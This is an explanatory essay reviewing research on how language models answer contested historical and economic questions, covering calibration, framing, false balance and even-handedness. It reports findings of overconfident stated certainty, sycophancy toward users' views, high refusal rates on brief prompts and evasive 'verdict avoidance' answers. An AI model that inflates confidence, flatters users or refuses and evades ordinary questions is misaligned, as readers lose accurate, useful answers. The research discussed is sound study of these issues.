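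In a follow-up, *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) looked at findings on which political views might matter. They asked four language models what result a supporter of government intervention would expect and what result a supporter of free markets would expect. They classed a finding as contested if the majority answers differed, as they did for 1,056 of the 10,490 findings. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications and accepted 94 and 98 per cent of them, although they saw each classification before judging it. The classification depends on what language models expect each political camp to predict, not on whether specialists who have read the evidence disagree, so a dispute like the one over settler death rates might not count as contested.

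The 20 models did worse on the contested findings. The proprietary ones averaged 60.8 per cent on these and 74.5 per cent on the rest. Some of this gap may come from 178 contested cases in which the result matched neither camp's expectation. The published averages imply that the proprietary models got only about a fifth of these cases right. Without these cases, their average on contested findings would be about 69 per cent. But the other findings also include hard cases, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to controversy.

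Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the evidence fitted the expectations of people who favour intervention. The average gap across all 20 was 10.5 percentage points, and it was still 9.5 points after the researchers matched the findings by difficulty. The three exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were among the newer models and showed a slight gap in the other direction. Gürdal and Torul found a different pattern in votes. Ten of their 15 models matched economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favour markets, slightly more often than those from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. A model's leaning therefore seems to depend on the measure, and neither study justifies calling models in general pro-market or pro-government.

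### Tests of historical knowledge

In 2024, researchers tested seven models against Seshat, a databank of historical knowledge about some 600 past societies. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46 per cent on questions with four options, where guessing would score 25, according to Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?* The models did best on the period from 8000 to 3000 BCE and worst on the period since 1500, which includes the Great Divergence. OpenAI's and Meta's models also did worse on sub-Saharan Africa. The questions asked whether historians have direct evidence for a fact or have to infer it, so the test covered part of the state of scholarship as well as the facts. Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the score is of little use for judging current ones.

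Newer tests give very different impressions of models depending on the questions. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), historians wrote 400 questions about the Chinese imperial examinations, which were used to select officials for over 1,300 years, and 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question. The best of 18 models scored 28 out of 100 across the questions on terms, facts and historical reasoning. In a separate comparison of prompts, one model reached 36. Low scores mostly reflect missing points that the historians wanted, rather than false statements.

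The models were weakest at integrating different viewpoints, the skill that matters most in answering a question about institutions, geography and culture. Most met between 2 and 12 per cent of the criteria for this skill, and the best met 23 per cent, though there were only 97 such criteria. Gao and colleagues also discarded questions that were too contested for stable marking criteria. They had good reasons, but the test therefore shows little about how models handle real disputes between historians.

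About 20 history professors and doctoral students also answered questions. The best models were competitive with them on historical reasoning and on writing examination essays in the classical style, but did far worse on terms and facts than historians who could use reference works.

Results from the Polish school-leaving examination in history are almost the opposite. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the papers from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6 per cent, while human candidates averaged 44.1 per cent. Every model placed at or above the 94th percentile of candidates. In most of their errors, the models put events in the wrong order or period, or treated a source as a plain description of the world without considering who wrote it and when.

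The essays are more relevant to contested questions. Some topics required models to argue against a given thesis, but they tended to agree with it anyway. GPT-5.4 failed to argue against the thesis in two-thirds of these essays, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 78 per cent of them. Taking the wrong side hardly affected the marks, which averaged 14.68 out of 15 for essays that did so and 14.69 for those that took the right side. A fluent essay could presumably earn full marks whether it argued that institutions explain the wealth of countries or that they don't.

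Neither examination had models report their confidence. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a June 2026 review, concluded that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, remained largely untested in the field of history.

No published test seems to cover the debate over institutions, geography and culture directly. The panel used by Gürdal and Torul is fairly close in subject, but only 30 of their 885 propositions were about economic development. An audit in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) is the closest in method. It uses one model to question another on contested topics, with example questions such as "What was the primary cause of the Bronze Age collapse?" A program counts the hedging words in each answer, and the audit tests whether more than a third of the answers contain none. This could catch a model that attributes the collapse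 to one cause without qualification. But a model that added "may" to every sentence would pass, and so would one that hedged about the wrong things, because the program doesn't compare the hedges with what archaeologists think.

### What training does to stated confidence

Developers usually teach a model to answer helpfully in three steps. They first train it on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the original model so its answers score higher with the reward model. If people prefer answers that sound sure, the model will learn to sound sure whether it is right or wrong.

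*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues on conceptual grounds, without new data, that raters prefer confident answers and mark down those that admit uncertainty. The experiments reviewed by *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) provide better evidence. Reward models often gave higher scores to confident answers whether or not they were correct, which made the models trained on those scores overconfident.

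Benchmarks encourage the same habit. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know. The paper also reviews evidence that later training makes models' calibration worse, which is why Kong and colleagues used versions from before the final stage of training as their reference.

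That evidence is mostly about the probabilities a model computes internally, which can differ from the confidence it writes down. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that after training on human ratings, the written figures are better calibrated than the internal probabilities, though still too high. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated written confidence to a small set of model components, and adjusting ten of them improved calibration considerably. All the models in that study had already gone through the later training. Nobody has yet compared the same components before and after it, so we don't know whether the training created them.

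Human ratings could also make a model's stated opinions milder. If raters dislike strong views on controversial subjects, a model might learn to write "agree" instead of "strongly agree". Gürdal and Torul suggest that this explains the missing strong votes. To look for hidden conviction, they compared each model's reasoning with sample justifications for the five possible votes, and estimated that the reasoning fitted "strongly agree" 22 per cent of the time. But the same method assigned 14 per cent to "strongly disagree", which experts chose in only 3 per cent of their responses, and its results matched the modal vote much less often than the models' actual votes did. The method may have picked up noise when comparing sentences.

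*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) found that when a model played the part of finance chiefs answering a business survey, its answers varied about 25 per cent less than those of the real executives. This fits the idea that models understate disagreement, but it doesn't show that training on human ratings is the cause. There is better evidence that training makes models overconfident than that it narrows the range of opinions they express.

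### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Since developers can choose what to reward, they can also reward calibration. The usual reward for a reasoning model is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* along with its answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

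Here *y* is the usual reward. Suppose the model has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If it claims to be certain, it gets 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. If it says 70 per cent, it gets 0.91 or −0.49, for an average of 0.49. A model that honestly reports a probability *p* of being right can expect a reward of *p*², which increases with *p*, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. It gains nothing by deliberately giving a bad answer and confidently predicting that it is wrong.

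One experiment compared ordinary training with a new reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, ordinary training left a calibration error of 0.37, and the new reward cut it to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other sets of questions that the model had not trained on, ordinary training raised the error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21. This is a big improvement, but the model's stated confidence was still off by about 20 percentage points on average.

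Later studies have mostly refined this approach. Stated confidence tends to cluster around a few high values even when the answers are wrong. To counter this, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first trained the model on confidence levels that reflected how often it had answered each question correctly. This initial training improved calibration under all five methods tested. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that the developer's choice of reward could make three small models more or less overconfident.

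*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) is the most relevant to contested questions because it trains models to give a range of possible answers instead of a single answer with one confidence level. A model that learned this well might give a probability for each of several explanations of the Great Divergence.

But these rewards need questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems and factual questions. A developer could use an expert panel's votes as the answer key, which might teach the model to report the state of scholarship accurately, though not to judge the causes for itself. Or the developer could train the model on questions with known answers and hope that the habit carries over to history. Nobody seems to have tested whether it does, and Damani and colleagues found that much of the gain was lost even on other questions with known answers.

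## How a true answer can still misrepresent a debate

Even a model with perfectly calibrated confidence could mislead someone about why some countries are rich. It might make ten true statements in favour of institutions and one in favour of geography, and the reader would conclude that the debate was nearly over. The problem is how the answer is framed, meaning which views it includes, in what order, at what length and in what words.

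### The parts of framing

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques that can slant a model's answer about politics while it still appears objective. Many of them require no false statements. Six choices seem to matter most in a scholarly dispute. Both sentences in each row below are true, but they leave different impressions.

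| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Views included | Europeans brought secure property rights to the colonies where many of them settled. | Europeans brought secure property rights, schools and trades to the colonies where many of them settled. |
| Order | Specialists agree that institutions matter, but they dispute the best-known estimate. | Specialists dispute the best-known estimate, but they agree that institutions matter. |
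| Length | Coal may have helped Britain. | Coal may have helped Britain, which had it close to its centres of industry, while China's main coalfields were far from the Yangzi Delta. |
| Verbs | McArthur and Sachs claimed that geography matters too, but Acemoglu and colleagues found no significant effect. | McArthur and Sachs found that geography matters too, but Acemoglu and colleagues claimed that it had no significant effect. |
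| Names attached | Three Nobel laureates defend the death rates against a critic. | The study's authors defend the death rates against an economist who checked their sources. |
| Question taken as asked | Mokyr traces the start of modern growth to useful knowledge. | Acemoglu and colleagues trace the income gap between former colonies to institutions. |

An answer that omits the schools makes property rights look like the only possible cause and leaves no room for Glaeser's objection about education. Readers tend to give more weight to whatever follows "but", and they are more likely to doubt something that was "claimed" than something that was "found". They may also side with "three Nobel laureates" over "a critic" before they have heard either argument.

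The choice of question may be the hardest to notice. Either sentence in the last row could open a reply to "Why are some countries rich and others poor?" without looking slanted, but readers of one would conclude that the answer is knowledge, and readers of the other that it is institutions.

One answer is rarely enough to show that a model is biased, because every answer has to put some explanation first. Phan and colleagues point out that each technique may be defensible on its own and that the pattern shows only in aggregate. If a model opens with institutions in 95 of 100 answers, researchers have reason to investigate whether it is biased.

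### False balance and false certainty

False balance means presenting views as equally supported when the evidence or the experts favour one of them. False certainty means presenting a disputed claim as settled. These are opposite errors, but one answer can contain both because it usually includes several claims.

Suppose a model writes that there is equally good evidence for and against the idea that Protestant belief made people work harder, and that economists have shown that better institutions would make Nigeria seven times as rich. The first claim is false balance, since most research finds no direct effect of religion. The second is false certainty, because the figure depends on the disputed death rates. No general instruction about caution can correct both errors. Telling the model to hedge more would improve the claim about Nigeria but make the one about Protestantism even vaguer,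 while telling it to be more decisive could fix the claim about Protestantism but leave the other error in place.

Reporting how many experts take each side may not prevent false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave participants a complete count of the experts on each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Their ratings of expert agreement distinguished less clearly between issues with broad agreement and issues without it. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, people who read the comments were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus. The University of Waterloo reports that the issues came from economics and film criticism, so the effect doesn't depend on a topic as heated as climate change. A model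 that gives accurate survey figures and then quotes one economist from each side could therefore undo much of the figures' benefit.

Weight-of-evidence reporting is a partial remedy for journalists. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* explains that the journalist finds out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tells the audience, without deciding who is right. *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* says the BBC has adopted this approach. In experiments described in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, a statement emphasising the consensus on climate change reduced the weight that participants gave to people who deny it.

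This may seem to conflict with Koehler's result, since Koehler's participants had the exact numbers, but people may find a sentence explaining the numbers easier to use than a count. Koehler also asked a different question, which was how far the experts agreed. In either case, a model should probably state the balance of opinion in words as well as figures. For the settler mortality study, it would have to say that specialists are split.

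### What framing does to readers

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether factually accurate AI summaries of history can shift people's views. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to create Ethnic Studies departments. Each participant read both summaries from one of four sources: Wikipedia, GPT-4o with ordinary instructions, GPT-4o primed with liberal survey answers, or GPT-4o primed with conservative ones. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

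| Summary | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. All three effects were statistically significant but small. With an effect of 0.14, a randomly chosen reader of the ordinary AI summary would hold a more liberal opinion than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the summaries made no difference.

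The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives. The ordinary summaries had no clear effect within any of these groups taken separately, so the evidence that GPT-4o shifts opinion without being told to is weaker than the evidence that deliberately slanted summaries do. The experiment covered only two events and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced. It shows that GPT-4o and Wikipedia framed the events differently but not which was closer to neutral.

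Some of the same researchers also tested how much people learned from AI summaries (Karell, Shu and colleagues 2025, *Generating the Past*). In the first of two experiments, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by experts. The ChatGPT readers answered more factual questions correctly, with an effect of 0.48. This result may overstate the AI's advantage, because the researchers had told ChatGPT which facts to include. The second experiment avoided that problem by asking only about facts that appeared in every version. It compared AI summaries with Wikipedia on both events, and the effect was again 0.48. Telling people that an AI had written the text made no significant difference. Karell and colleagues suggest that AI summaries are easier to remember because they are clearer, and the ones they tested did tend to have shorter sentences.

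The slanted summaries also taught people more facts than Wikipedia did. The second experiment apparently used the same participants as the study of opinions, since the events, the four kinds of summary and the sample size match. If so, the people who read the liberal summaries learned more facts and also moved further to the left. Someone who tested only their knowledge of the facts would have judged those summaries a success and missed the change in opinion. Neither paper measured readers' beliefs about how far historians agree about the events, although a good answer to a contested question should leave readers with a fairly accurate idea of that.

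Readers can also notice a slant without changing their minds. In *Lost Before Translation*, a 2026 study of text passed between AI models, participants read about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The original text scored 6.46 out of 7 for presenting both sides fairly. After AI models had passed it along about a hundred times, it still contained the same arguments but scored only 4.46. Support for hosting the speaker hardly changed. Readers' fairness ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring an answer's effect on their beliefs, and vice versa.

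### Answers that change with the person asking

The framing of an answer can also depend on the language of the question. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, put 14 statements to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. One statement, much like the causal claims in persistence studies, was that many negative traits of modern Romanian society stem from the Phanariot period, when the Ottomans appointed princes from Greek families to rule the Romanian lands. The models responded to each statement with a yes or no, a score from 1 to 10, and an essay, whose stance another model rated.

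The models gave nearly the same verdict in all four languages on whether the Antonescu regime was responsible for crimes committed during the Holocaust in Romania. Their answers differed more on statements closer to national narratives. Agreement with the models' overall consensus fell to 15 per cent in Russian on the statement that the early contributions of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler, to people's welfare were "irrefutable". It fell to 38 per cent in Hungarian on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918. Translation may explain some of this, since a word like "irrefutable" can be stronger in one language than in another. But someone who asks about a border dispute in the language of one of the two countries may well get that country's version.

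The models also changed sides between formats, sometimes answering yes and then giving a low score. Their yes-or-no answers varied even when the question stayed the same. Cocu and colleagues asked each question four times, and all four answers matched in 75 per cent of cases in English and Hungarian, 78 per cent in Romanian and 81 per cent in Russian. These figures make the models look less consistent than they are, because a model that gives the same answer 95 per cent of the time will produce four matching answers in only about 81 per cent of cases (0.95⁴). The instructions also ruled out "It depends", so a model that was unsure had to pick a side and would often pick differently the next time. Flips between identical questions are therefore weak evidence of bias, much weaker than systematic differences between languages.

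Forced choices have caused the same problem in research on politics. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that a small Llama model gave neutral answers with several perspectives to all 84 open-ended prompts. It suggests that the left-wing lean found in earlier tests may come partly from making models agree or disagree. Wording can also determine whether a model answers at all. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a test on Swiss referendums, Gemini refused 98 per cent of brief questions in German but only 13 per cent when the prompt gave the full context. Researchers who want to know how a model frames the standing prompt should therefore mostly ask it the way people do and let it answer at length.

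People often reveal their own opinion when they ask a question. Someone might write that all this talk of institutions is Western propaganda, and then ask why some countries are rich. The usual worry is sycophancy, that a model may tell people what they seem to want to hear. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether a user's doubt pushes models into false balance on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, where the scientific consensus is strong. It collected 135,000 answers from three small open models, using questions that ranged in tone from neutral to strongly sceptical.

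None of the models switched to false balance when the user was sceptical. On climate change, Llama used language asserting the consensus nearly three times as often with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one, and its hedging barely changed. Qwen asserted the consensus somewhat more often but in a softer tone, and Mistral's answers hardly changed. But Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths were weaker with a sceptical user. Over five increasingly sceptical turns about climate change, its statements of fact also weakened, although its rebuttals of myths grew stronger. Cheon does not claim that the results hold for larger models.

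A model is right to be firm when the consensus is strong, but the same firmness could do harm in a historical dispute. About half of the specialists surveyed by Buchner and colleagues leaned towards Albouy, so many experts share a user's doubts about the settler mortality estimates. If the model responded to those doubts by defending the estimates more forcefully, it would move towards false certainty. The user's opinion shouldn't change the model's confidence in either direction, because it isn't evidence about colonial death rates, but it could reasonably change how much space the model gives to the point in doubt.

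### Testing and training for even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as one for an essay in favour of a Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay in favour of a Republican policy. The test uses 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A second model grades whether both responses show similar depth, engagement and evidence. The test also measures how often the responses acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

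Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, which could have favoured the company's own two models. However, GPT-5's grades matched Claude's 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. The more serious limits are that the test mostly covers American politics and assesses only one reply at a time.

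When Phan and colleagues used the same set of paired requests on newer models, GPT-5.5 scored 90, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91 and Claude Opus 4.7 90, but Grok 4.3 scored only 53. Differences in set-up may explain part of the drop from Grok 4 to Grok 4.3, but the drop is still a reason not to assume that a new version is as balanced as the last.

Phan and colleagues also built a stricter test, in which they ask a model to praise and to criticise each topic in 50 opposed pairs, such as socialism and capitalism. They measure sentiment consistency, which is whether the tone and framing match across a pair, and helpfulness consistency, which is whether the model gives each request a direct, substantive answer. A model can score well on sentiment consistency by being equally evasive about everything. Adding Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7 had roughly this effect, raising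 its sentiment score from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent and lowering its helpfulness score from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent.

Their remedy, consistency training, rewards both at once. For prompts about balance, a judge model compares each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and the reward is

reward = closeness to the midpoint × helpfulness

The reward multiplies the two parts, so an answer that says nothing useful earns little or no reward, however balanced it is. For other prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness. After training on about 1,000 prompts, the small open model Qwen3-14B improved from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent on tone and from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent on helpfulness. The best of the larger models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 and 87.6 per cent. Qwen also improved from 82 to 98 per cent on Anthropic's paired requests, which it had not trained on, so its improvement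 was not specific to one test.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to get balanced answers from slanted training data. They trained a small Llama model on articles written from four political positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each prompt with the position of its article. When they then gave the model a label it had never seen in training, "UNBIASED", it scored 64.8 per cent for even-handedness, compared with 49.8 for a model trained on the same articles without labels and 49.4 for one trained with shuffled labels.

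The original model, with no extra training, scored 82.0, although it refused more often. The labels therefore recovered only about half of the points lost by training on the slanted data. Harris and colleagues present this as a small proof of concept, and the grader came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the articles. The idea is still interesting for history, because much of a model's training text about the wealth of countries was written by people arguing for one explanation. Labels such as "written by an advocate of geography" might help a model separate evidence from advocacy, but nobody seems to have tried this.

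### Looking fair by saying nothing

In the instructions for their judge model, Phan and colleagues warn against "verdict avoidance", meaning a long answer that lists facts about both sides, evaluates none of them, and ends with a remark such as "X remains a significant debate". Such an answer looks balanced because it contains no judgement that could be biased. They suggest checking whether the conclusion could be attached to any topic.

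"The role of institutions remains complex and debated" fails this check, since the sentence would work just as well with coal or Protestantism in it. "The evidence that institutions matter is strong, but the best-known estimate of how much they matter rests on doubtful data" passes. It is heavily qualified, and the judge's instructions say that a qualified verdict can earn full marks. "Nobody has shown that coal was necessary" is also a verdict, because someone could check it and disagree. (Whether a model should offer a judgement of its own or only describe the field is a separate question, and a description of the field can be just as empty.)

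Calling a question complex can also hide a one-sided answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which sets out editorial standards for neutrality, requires that any claim of "nuance" be backed by content that is actually complex. A model might call the effect of colonialism "complicated" whenever the evidence reflects badly on Europe, but state the benefits of trade without qualification. Each sentence might be defensible, but the caveats would all favour one side.

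### How far political tests apply to scholarly disputes

Tests of political balance mostly assume two sides that deserve equal treatment. That is reasonable when people disagree about values. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides, and as equally as possible. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 issues. The answers that met this standard most often gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percentage points.

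Stray and colleagues chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. The restriction matters because one paragraph per side is very close to the format that obscured expert agreement in Koehler's experiments. Applied to Max Weber's thesis, that format would give Protestant belief as much room as the better-supported literacy explanation. Supporters of both explanations might approve, but the reader would be misinformed. *A dangerous balancing act* notes that false balance, itself a bias, usually comes from trying to avoid bias.

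The midpoint in consistency training has a similar weakness. It lies halfway between two examples, so it depends on how extreme they are. If one example said that institutions explain everything and the other that geography does, the training would reward an even split, whatever the evidence showed. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus, and their filter for training topics excludes both history without a policy dimension and technical debates. The development debate also has at least three sides, which often answer different questions, and a scholar can accept parts of all three.

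The parts of these tests that do apply here cover requests for a particular point of view. If one student asks for the best case for institutions and another for the best case for geography, both should get a serious essay, and evaluators can check this with paired prompts. *NewsBench* (2026) sorts prompts by type before judging neutrality. An answer to "Make the case for geography" can be one-sided. "Why did Europe's superior culture make it rich?" contains a loaded premise, which the model should correct without denying that culture mattered. "Should former colonial powers pay compensation?" is a question of value and calls for something like the balance that Stray and colleagues measured. The standing prompt is mostly a question of fact, so the space and confidence given to each explanation should depend on the evidence for it.

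Researchers could adapt the paired method to such questions by testing whether a model applies the same standard of proof to each explanation. They could describe an invented study with borrowed data and a weak instrument, present it once as evidence for institutions and once as evidence for geography, and check whether the model raises the same objections. They could then improve the data in only one version. A good model should treat that version as stronger evidence, even though it would lose points on a test that required equal treatment.

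## Whether a model should report the field, judge the evidence or withhold a verdict

Even if a model can describe how specialists disagree about why some countries are richer than others, and has weighed the evidence itself, it still has to decide what to tell the person who asked. It could report the specialists' views, giving each one space in proportion to how many hold it. It could state its own conclusion and how sure it is. Or it could set out the competing explanations and let the person draw a conclusion.

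All three policies require some judgement from the model. A model that reports the field has to decide who counts as a specialist, and one that withholds a verdict still has to decide which explanations to include. The policies differ on whether the reader should come away with the field's conclusion, the model's or their own.

### Reporting the field

The case for reporting has three premises. People who can't assess the evidence do better by following specialists than by guessing. Agreement among specialists is evidence that a claim is true. And a model can find out how specialists are divided and describe it accurately.

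It is hard to know which specialists to follow. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests five things a novice can look at when two experts disagree: the arguments each one gives, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials and standing, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thought track records might be the most useful. For example, a novice who can't check the calculations behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether it happens.

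Economic historians can't point to successful predictions, as astronomers can with eclipses, but they do sometimes find out that they were wrong. Better income data, for example, persuaded Pomeranz to accept an earlier date for the Great Divergence. A field whose members change their minds in response to data deserves more trust than one whose members never do, even if nobody can check its main conclusions.

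Whether agreement is evidence depends on how it came about. Boaz Miller argued in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) that a consensus is more likely to reflect knowledge when the people who hold it share standards of evidence, come from varied backgrounds, and rely on several lines of evidence that agree. The belief that institutions matter does fairly well by this test, because divided countries, statistics and case histories all support it. A consensus on the exact size of the effect would do badly if it relied on one set of death rates.

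Counting specialists' views is particularly unreliable in small fields. If twelve specialists all trained with one of two professors, a vote of eight to four may mostly reflect a disagreement between those professors. Ideology can distort the count in larger fields too. Suppose 80 per cent of a field favours government intervention and 20 per cent favours free markets, and that a claim about colonialism convinces 70 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. Then 60 per cent of the field accepts the claim. If the groups swapped sizes, only 30 per cent would accept it, even though the evidence would be the same.

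A defender of reporting can answer that the model should describe these divisions instead of giving one total. Agreement between people with opposite politics is much better evidence than a majority within one camp, and a reader can understand that if the model explains it. This is a good answer when the information exists, but no survey seems to provide it for the standing prompt, so a reporting model has to state that it is inferring the balance of opinion.

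Whole fields can also be wrong. In the early twentieth century, many historians followed Ulrich B. Phillips in believing that slavery in the American South had become unprofitable before the Civil War. In 1958 the economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer compared slave prices with the income that slaves' labour brought their owners, and found returns similar to those on other investments. A model that reported the field's view in 1940 would have repeated the mistake, even though Phillips had published slave prices decades earlier and comparing them with income might have revealed it.

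### Judging the evidence

The main argument for having a model judge the evidence is that it might catch such mistakes. Supporters of this approach assume that people who ask why some countries are rich usually want to know the reasons rather than what economists think, that a capable model can weigh the evidence well enough for its opinion to be useful, and that stating the opinion does more good than harm.

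Readers may mistake the model's opinion for the consensus, but the model can prevent much of this by labelling the opinion as its own. Stating an opinion may also be more honest than hiding it. A model that favours institutional explanations is likely to show it through the order in which it presents explanations, the space it gives each one and the verbs it chooses, and readers can allow for a bias more easily if they know about it.

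The objection about competence is harder to answer. A computer program can check a mathematical proof line by line, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Nobody can check Mokyr's account of useful knowledge that way, and a fluent argument about it can look much like a sound one. The model's judgment may also reflect the popularity of certain books as well as the evidence in them.

Historians also lack such proof, and people still reasonably consult them. Models have also improved at tasks that resemble research judgement, such as predicting study results in tests by Lee and colleagues. A model that can read the archives, rerun the statistics and compare both with the Chinese evidence may eventually judge some questions better than any one specialist.

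A model should be very accurate before it overrules a consensus. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 claims that specialists agree on are false. If a model disputes 40 of these 50, but also 10 per cent of the 950 true ones, it will be wrong in 95 of its 135 disputes.

| | Model disputes 10% of true claims | Model disputes 2% of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| False claims disputed | 40 | 40 |
| True claims disputed | 95 | 19 |
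| Share of disputes in which the model is right | 30% | 68% |
| Claims the model gets right | 895 | 971 |
| Claims the specialists get right | 950 | 950 |

In the left-hand column, a reader would do better to ignore the model whenever it disagrees with the specialists, even though it catches most of their mistakes, but in the right-hand column the reader should usually believe it. Fairly small improvements in the model's judgement can therefore change which policy is better. The figures are invented, and nobody knows which column describes current models on questions about historical causes.

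When specialists are split, a model that judges the evidence itself has no consensus to overrule. If it gives its own view of the settler mortality study, it can't do much worse than the majority, which was only 51 per cent. A model therefore risks least by judging on these questions, where reporting the field is also least helpful, although it is hardest here to tell whether the model judged well.

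### One opinion for millions of readers

A popular model with a mistaken theory of the Industrial Revolution could mislead many millions of people in the same direction, while a historian with the same theory may mislead a few thousand readers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives this as a reason for caution. It warns that a model that nudges people towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, and aims to avoid "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views".

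A model could narrow the range of views people hold even if it were perfectly calibrated. Suppose the evidence justifies 60 per cent confidence that institutions explain more than half of the income gap between Chile and Nigeria. Ten thousand students who read different books about the gap might split roughly 60 to 40. If they all ask the same model, and remember only that the answer was "probably institutions", nearly all of them will favour the institutional explanation.

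This matters for research as well as for public opinion. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do better when some of its members pursue the less promising theory, since it might turn out to be right. In computer simulations that Kevin Zollman published in 2010, simulated researchers who all saw each other's results immediately agreed sooner but were more likely to settle on the worse of two options, because a run of bad luck could put everyone off the better one. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later used simulations to show that this happens only when the problem is hard, for instance because the two options are almost equally good. Explaining the Great Divergence is probably hard enough for the same thing to happen.

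Some evidence suggests that models make people's work more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that writers who took ideas from a language model wrote short stories that readers rated more highly but that resembled each other more. Gürdal and Torul found that models' answers agree with each other much more often than economists' answers do, so consulting several models would restore only part of the variety. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who ask models about history end up with a narrower range of opinions.

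Encyclopedias and school textbooks also narrow opinion to some extent, and few people want them withdrawn. Reporting the field or withholding a verdict can narrow it too. If every model lists institutions, geography and culture, fewer readers will think of demography or colonialism. Judging is riskier because it supplies a conclusion, which is easier to remember than the reasons. A model could reduce the risk by giving a probability instead of a bare verdict, and by including the best argument against its view. A student who learns that the model gives its answer a 60 per cent probability, and that coal is the main reason for doubt, has some reason to study coal.

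### Leaving the verdict to the reader

A model that withholds a verdict avoids giving every reader the same conclusion. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives the underlying reason: "forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity" (OpenAI, 2025). Withholding a verdict also rests on the assumptions that a model's verdict tends to replace the reader's own thinking and that a reader with a fair account of the arguments can reach a sensible conclusion.

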